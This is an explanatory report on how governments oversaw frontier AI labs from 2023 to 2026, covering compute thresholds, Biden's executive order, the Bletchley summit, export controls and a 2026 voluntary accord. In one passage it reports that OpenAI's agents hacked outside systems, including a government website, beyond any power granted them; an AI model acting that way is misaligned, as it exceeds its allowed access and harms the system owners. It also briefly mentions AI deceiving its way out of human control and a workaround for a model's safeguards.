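# How governments responded to frontier AI in late 2023, and whether they could oversee the labs

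## What was a frontier lab in 2023, and which laws applied to it?

A frontier lab is a company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known labs in 2023 were OpenAI, which made ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded two years earlier; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company. Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, promises and institutions through which governments and companies try to control these models. It became an urgent policy issue in 2023, when the United States, Britain and the European Union all tried to set terms for the few companies that build them.

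In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), proposed a more demanding definition. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. (EU law uses a similar term, general-purpose AI model.) The paper defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a chemical weapon or evading human control by deception. Anderljung and colleagues included models that "could" have such capabilities because they wanted precautions to begin before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They did not think that any model then in use had reached that point. They also conceded that their definition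 was too imprecise to write into law, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a rough way to identify frontier models.

Governments had begun to pay attention some months earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had over a million users within five days, according to TIME's review of AI policy in 2023. Officials had thought of AI mainly as a tool for sorting and recognising patterns. Now anyone could use it to produce text, which raised questions about misinformation, copyright and cyberattacks. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. In May the heads of the leading labs joined hundreds of researchers in signing a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war.

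### The law in autumn 2023

No Western country had a statute for frontier models in 2023. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021 but had not finished it. Labs were still subject to the laws that applied to other companies. Company law set their directors' duties, competition law covered mergers and anti-competitive conduct, securities law covered what they told investors, and consumer law covered what they told customers. OpenAI was also subject to charity law because a nonprofit controlled its business.

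President Biden's executive order on AI made the same point in October, that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Regulators were already acting on that principle. *Governments race to regulate AI tools* (Reuters, 2023) listed a consumer protection investigation of OpenAI by the US Federal Trade Commission, and inquiries into ChatGPT by the privacy authorities of France, Spain and Poland. The European authorities had a stronger legal basis, because the EU's general data protection law had applied since 2018, while the United States still had no federal privacy law (S&P Global, *How 4 major governments are regulating generative AI*, 2023).

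These laws, however, dealt with other harms. Italy could take ChatGPT off its market over personal data, but that power did not depend on how capable or dangerous the underlying model was. Until Biden's order introduced reporting duties, none of these laws generally required a lab to tell a government what it was training, or to show that a model was safe before releasing it. China went further with its temporary rules of August 2023, which required companies to submit a security assessment and obtain clearance before offering an AI product to the public. By early December, its internet regulator had approved 15 services, according to S&P Global. The rules also served political control, since they banned content that might subvert state power.

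### Models, uses and companies

A government writing new rules for AI must decide what the rules apply to. It can regulate models, for instance by requiring developers to test any model that meets certain criteria for dangerous capabilities, however customers later use it. It can regulate uses, so that an employer who screens job applicants with AI has duties whoever built the model. Or it can oversee the companies that build models, and examine how they make decisions, protect their secrets and handle warnings from their staff.

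Real laws mix these approaches. The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act* (2025). It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict conditions for others, such as those in education and employment. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was a purer case of model regulation. It would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but the governor vetoed it.

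*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for regulating the company itself. (Dean Ball joined the White House science office after writing it.) They argue that rules on uses can be as heavy as rules on models, because the cost of compliance deters customers from adopting AI, and that rules on models depend on a technical property that may soon stop indicating how dangerous a model is. They would instead regulate companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a certain sum. A regulator could then examine risks that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as whether an insider could sabotage the systems that keep a company's AI safe. American law has long regulated banks and insurers at the company level, since their products also change quickly.

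Spending is also a proxy. A rule based on it would miss a lab that reached the frontier cheaply, and somebody would have to define which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose keeping the other kinds of rule but giving them less weight. Their distinction is especially useful for understanding the events of late 2023. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The dismissal concerned control of the company and involved no change to a model or its uses, so rules about models or uses would not have applied.

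### How a compute threshold works

Legislators in 2023 mostly chose to regulate models, and they needed a test for which models to cover. Both Washington and Brussels settled on a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one elementary piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For many large language models a simple approximation gives the total:

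**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, and roughly four more to work out how the parameter should change.

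Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, and a little over a third of the 10^26 at which the US executive order required companies to report. The model's training compute would therefore have triggered extra duties in Europe but no reporting duty in America. A close real example is Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training budget as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

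The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, recommends the formula only for some large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. For these, the usual practice is to count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does. A developer may also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent with either method. For the worked example, this gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which is still between the two thresholds.

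The number measures the total operations performed in training, not their speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, can perform at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The model in the example would therefore occupy at least 19,000 such chips for ten weeks, and twice as many if they ran at half their peak speed. Training on that scale is expensive and hard to hide. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26. These estimates assume what they call an optimistic price and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

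Training compute appeals to regulators because a lab can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and small firms mostly fall below the threshold. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting its training data, which tends to make it more capable, which tends to make it riskier, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler therefore defend the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and advise against using it to decide what safeguards a model needs. The EU's rule works somewhat like this. Article 51 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", but also lets the Commission designate models below that line.

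The most serious gap in the compute rules is computation done after the main training run, either in later stages of training or when the model is in use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that compute rules were developed when progress came mainly from larger training runs. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any departure from that pattern to be gradual. That September OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering and did better the longer it reasoned. None of the computation used for that reasoning counts as training. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the American threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the later stages of training grew from about 1 per cent of total training compute to between 10 and 20 per cent by 2025.

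So it matters which computation a regulator counts. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, because developers fine-tune a model many times and would otherwise have to report repeatedly. The EU includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, but leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, so the smaller model can acquire some of the parent's ability without most of the parent's computation being counted toward it.

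Outsiders can seldom check a model's training compute, because many labs do not publish the figures needed to calculate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on what is known of its hardware and training time. For some other models, it infers compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Epoch's estimates are roughly right, GPT-4 was already above the European threshold in 2023, but no model on its list from that year came near the US threshold, which was aimed at future models. The largest, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

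A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

### Chronology, July to December 2023

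Most of these dates appear in the year-end round-ups by Reuters and TIME.

- **July:** The US Federal Trade Commission opens a consumer protection investigation of OpenAI.
- **21 July:** Seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House.
- **August:** China's temporary rules on generative AI take effect.
- **26 October:** The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announces a 39-member advisory body on AI.
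- **26 October:** The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces an AI safety institute.
- **30 October:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **30 October:** The G7 countries agree an 11-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- **1 November:** Twenty-eight countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain.
- **1 November:** The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announces an American AI safety institute.
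- **2 November:** Leading developers agree at the summit to work with governments on testing new models before release.
- **November:** Talks on the AI Act stall after France, Germany and Italy push for lighter rules on foundation models.
- **17 November:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman.
- **Night of 21–22 November:** OpenAI announces that Altman will return as chief executive.
- **27 November:** The United States, Britain and more than a dozen other countries publish non-binding recommendations on AI security.
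- **8 December:** EU governments and legislators reach a provisional deal on the AI Act.

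## What did the United States do, and what could it compel?

The Biden administration obtained safety promises from the leading labs in July 2023, and in October it ordered them to report on their work. Only Congress could give an agency general power to approve or refuse new models, but it held hearings and closed meetings throughout the year without passing a law.

### The promises of July 2023

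After a White House meeting in May 2023, officials asked the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draw up safety rules for their own companies. Microsoft sent in suggestions. Its president, Brad Smith, said the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, sent them back with instructions to add more promises (Deccan Herald, December 2023). Smith called the method "brilliant" because officials did not have to propose ideas that might prove impractical. It also let the companies write the first draft, and their promises included outside testing, which most of them were already doing.

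Seven companies made the commitments on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release, partly through outside experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. They agreed to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, study risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

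The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which exempted GPT-4 and its competitors. The companies set no deadlines and named nobody to check on them. They promised to test for dangerous capabilities but did not promise to hold back a model that had them. They said the commitments would last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, so both sides presented them as a stopgap. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia and IBM, joined in September.

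### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 had more force because its main demands on the labs rested on a statute, the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry toward military needs. Section 705 also lets a president demand reports and records from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is too small to deter a frontier lab, but the risk of prosecution might persuade it to comply.

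Section 4.2 of the White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, contains the reporting duties. They applied to companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples, which included automated cyberattacks, resembled those in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more exact technical test, the order applied the duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences.

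A company above the threshold had to give the government, on a continuing basis:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training against intruders
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over results only from tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

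Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had a separate duty to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations at which a model became reportable. At half that speed, it would take about 23 days. The government would therefore learn of any site powerful enough to train such a model in a few weeks. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules, under a different statute, requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

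The executive order did not let officials stop a company from releasing a model. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which authorizes the government to gather information, and a president cannot create a licensing system for an industry by order alone. The order set no standard that a model had to meet, and companies did not need the Commerce Department's approval to release one. An official who read an alarming test result could have asked the company to wait, warned other agencies or looked for authority in another statute. The public might not have learned of the result, because section 705 generally protects information that companies submit in confidence.

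Even the reporting system was never finished. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first released model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, the month after the order ended. Officials probably learned something about the labs' plans and security through the order, but they had little chance to find out whether reports on finished models would have changed anything.

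### Hearings, forums and the proposal for a licence

Some senators wanted the government to have the power to refuse AI developers a licence. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, then held further hearings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified in July, and Brad Smith testified in September.

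On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the data it used and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not claim the immunity that US law gives websites for what their users post. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, gave officials no equivalent licence to refuse or withdraw.

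Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. With the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he organised nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. These were private meetings where invited guests talked and senators mostly listened. The guests at the first included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand, but they disagreed about what that role should be.

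The later forums took up innovation, work, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, catastrophic risk, and national security. More than 150 people took part over the series, and they were a more varied group than the guests photographed at the first meeting. The forum on catastrophic risk included Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with two opponents of licensing, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado. But the forums could not write or amend a bill, and senators of both parties, including Hawley, complained about the closed doors.

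In May 2024 the four organisers published a "roadmap" instead of a bill. It called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and left regulation to the Senate's committees. It encouraged them to work out when the law should require testing before deployment, the question that mattered most for frontier labs. In July the Commerce Committee approved some lighter measures, including one that would have given the new AI safety institute a statutory basis, but the full Senate never voted on them. Republicans controlled the House, where a bipartisan task force recommended in December 2024 that Congress proceed step by step.

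Several things account for the failure. Senators who wanted rules disagreed over whether to regulate models or their uses, and many feared slowing American companies in a race with China. They also depended on the companies to explain the technology. Schumer's forums, which were meant to build agreement before anyone drafted a law, took up the months when public attention was greatest. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed it.

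### The case for restraint

Opponents of licensing had arguments that applied even if AI could cause harm. Ng said lawmakers should regulate applications, since the same technology can serve good and bad ends and its maker cannot foresee them all. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which someone might put in a blender or a bomb. He also suspected that some large companies were encouraging fear of AI because strict rules would burden competitors who gave their models away. On that view, Altman's request for licensing might have been self-interested, since OpenAI could afford to comply more easily than a start-up could.

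William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told Blumenthal's subcommittee in September 2023 that uncontrollable general intelligence was science fiction, and that people would always decide how much power to give AI systems. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that by September 2026 OpenAI's agents had hacked several outside systems, including an Australian government website. The hacks weaken Dally's argument because nobody had decided to give the agents that power, though they do not prove that people will lose control of AI.

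The Trump administration has relied mainly on arguments about competition and existing law. Trump said in September 2026 that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and that the United States was leading "by a lot", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and now also Trump's chief adviser on AI, argues that consumer protection and product liability laws can already deal with AI's harms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him comparing AI to aviation, an industry he says the country promoted while also promoting safety.

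Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it generally works after someone has been hurt, and it is a poor answer to an accident too large for any company to pay for. Clayton's comparison with aviation works against his own position, because an airliner needs a federal certificate before it can carry passengers. The stronger objection to licensing is that a regulator would need a reliable test to tell safe models from dangerous ones, and nobody had one in 2023.

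### From revocation to export controls

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duties without a vote, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress.

With no federal rules for frontier models, the administration tried to limit state AI rules. Its allies in Congress first tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

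The order could put pressure on states but could not repeal their laws. Alan Butler, head of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued this since the order appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Pressure may still have an effect. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

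On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) treats it as a return to Biden's policy, but Biden's order required companies to hand over information about a model, including their own test results, without giving officials the model itself. Trump's order lets officials examine the model, but only if the company agrees.

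Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration used a much stronger power and imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. Mythos was exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, and Fable was a version with extra safeguards for public use. The government acted after Amazon reported a way around those safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models, and the company disabled both for its customers.

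The government eased the controls on 26 June, letting Anthropic supply Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and lifted them on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman accepted the need for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

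The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major American use of export control law against AI models rather than chips. The government could therefore force a lab to withdraw a model. The modern export control statute dates from 2018, so Biden's officials had it too, but they had not yet tried to use it this way. Whether a court would have upheld the controls is unknown, because Anthropic negotiated.

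Export control is nonetheless an odd basis for overseeing labs. It governs who may receive a technology, so it is much better suited to a model that foreign hackers might misuse than to one that is dangerous in its own developer's hands. The government had not published any test that Fable had failed, and other labs could not tell from the episode what would trigger the next ban. Gold took this as evidence that there was no consistent framework for regulating AI.

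### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI, and a separate order that day required federal agencies to use it. The executives were Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's agents had already carried out their hacks, and the day before the signing, the company had held back a new model for failing to meet its safety standards.

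Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord, which calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes any problems.

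Much of this was new compared with 2023, but the accord also left out a good deal of what the labs had promised then:

| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Company's own checks | Tests before release | Monitoring during training and deployment, with an internal team to check the controls |
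| Outside checks | Experts test models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Board of directors | No commitment | Independent committee oversees controls and audits |
| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | Regular meetings between companies on standards |
| Publication | Each model's abilities, limits and suitable uses | No commitment among the four layers |
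| Security of model weights | Protection against theft and insiders | No specific commitment among the four layers |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or similar labels | No commitment among the four layers |
| Future law | Commitments last until regulation replaces them | "It may make sense to codify these steps" |

The accord's biggest change is that it covers how a company governs itself. The 2023 commitments were mostly about models and did not cover boards, and OpenAI's board crisis came four months later. The accord also covers models during training, when a dangerous system might already do damage inside the company, whereas the 2023 commitments concentrated on what happened before a public release.

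The audit provision is weaker than it first appears, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. A lab with modest controls could pass if they worked as planned. The company also chooses its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no common method of testing. Nothing in the four layers requires the auditor to publish its findings or send them to a regulator, so a critical report could go no further than the company's board. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), and thought it better than companies grading only their own. But the accord asks for an independent auditor, and a competitor would hardly be independent.

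The board committee has similar limits. Its members are supposed to be independent, but the accord does not define independence, and they remain directors of the company they oversee. They are supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord gives outsiders no way to act if they fail. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke on the day of the signing of "consequences" for companies that fell short. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no consequences for those companies.

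Microsoft and Amazon, two important companies that had made the 2023 commitments, stayed outside the accord. Microsoft's Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord probably changed the administration's position more than the companies', because several of them had already promised outside evaluation. Sacks had earlier dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and Eastland describes officials as suspicious of the evaluators' politics.

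On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. He linked the force to the accord, but it had no stated enforcement role when El Cronista covered the announcement in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

### Bills in Congress at the end of 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate about whether Congress should override state AI laws. It has passed narrower laws that touch on AI, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

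The leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. It would also establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that tests models, and fund it with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

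The bill as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft limited such a bar to three years, and that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued in a debate that even three years is too long for a technology that changes so quickly. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, replied that companies need one set of rules for all 50 states, and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. His association estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 from overriding state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA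 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

On 19 November Trahan proposed a change that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte still hopes to pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, but some are resisting a special House panel on AI that would take work from their committees. Senate Democrats have re-elected Schumer as their leader over a rival who wanted a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

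## What did the Bletchley Park summit and Britain's voluntary approach achieve?

Britain was the first country to persuade the leading labs to let government staff test models before release. It relied on the companies' consent and gained no legal right to see a model or delay its release. Several labs gave British testers access to unreleased models, but the labs decided which models to share, when and on what terms.

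### Expertise before law

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, made the case for this approach six days before the summit opened. He said that only the companies building AI were then testing its safety, that they did not always understand what their models might become able to do, and that competition pushed them to work fast. He added that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. He concluded that the state should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". But he also refused to rush into regulation. He wanted to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something the government did not yet fully understand. Britain would first build its own expertise in a new AI Safety Institute.

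Limited understanding of AI is a better reason to hold off on detailed safety standards than on a duty to give access. Parliament could have required labs to submit models for testing without knowing much about how the models worked, and the government would have learned more from the tests. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought Sunak was still letting companies mark their own homework, because his plan would identify problems without any mechanism to limit the harm.

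In August, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). Under the government's March policy, existing regulators were to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, but had no new legal duty to do so. The committee agreed that existing regulators should do the work, but wanted a law obliging them to take the principles into account and a review of whether they needed new powers. Its main worry was delay. An election was approaching, and the committee expected that if the government missed the coming session of Parliament, no law could pass until late 2025. It feared that the EU's AI Act might have become the standard elsewhere by then. Sunak had told MPs in July that the early stages might not need legislation, because officials could get access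 to the models and evaluate them.

The two sides disagreed less than they appeared to. The bill the committee described would have strengthened the regulators of particular industries, but it would not have licensed frontier labs or given the government access to their models.

The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the laws the British government planned for the next session, contained no AI bill. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, called this "disappointing" in *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). An official soon confirmed that the government had no plans for an AI bill, according to Research Professional News' *Government official admits there will be no AI bill*. Later that month, a member of the House of Lords introduced a bill to create an AI Authority and require every business that used AI to appoint an AI officer, according to Privacy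 Laws & Business' *Bill proposes an AI Authority*. The bill lapsed with the 2024 election.

### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

Sunak invited China to the summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, although he expected criticism for it. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They also agreed that the developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce the dangers. The declaration created no legal duties and left each country free to choose its own rules. Its value was diplomatic, because rival powers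 had signed a shared description of the risks a week after Sunak complained that governments had no common understanding of them.

To develop that understanding, the countries agreed to support an international report on the science of advanced AI. Sunak modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, with advisers from the countries at the summit. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the group would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The group published its first full report in January 2025.

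According to the same paper, the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its first tests were to cover help with crimes and weapons, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. None of the tests concerned how a lab makes decisions or who can overrule its leaders.

Sunak ended the summit by announcing a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release, as City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported. The parties were ten countries, the EU, and companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China was not a party.

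The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is weaker than Sunak's description. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test the models developed in their own countries, both before and after release. But the text contains no promise by any company to hand over a model, no minimum time for testing, and no procedure for a model that did badly. The focus on where models are developed also left Britain in an awkward position, since most of the labs were American. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London but belonged to an American company.

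### The companies' safety policies and the G7 code

In September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October. The same day, the government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, guidance with 42 recommended practices in nine categories. The most demanding category was "responsible capability scaling". A company following it would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and what level of danger would make it slow down or pause. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* made clear that companies did not have to follow the guidance.

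Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the guidance in a rapid review hosted by a research centre at Cambridge University. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for every practice its policy clearly met, one for a practice it might meet and none for one it did not meet. Out of a possible 84 points, Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 per cent, OpenAI 74 per cent, Amazon 58 per cent and Meta 48 per cent. Meta lost points mainly on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, which are harder for a company that gives its models away.

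Under this scoring, a company that "might" meet every practice would score 50 per cent without clearly meeting any. Anthropic's 82 per cent is about 69 of a possible 84 points, which it could have earned by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices. The researchers also graded what companies had written, so the scores don't show whether companies followed their policies.

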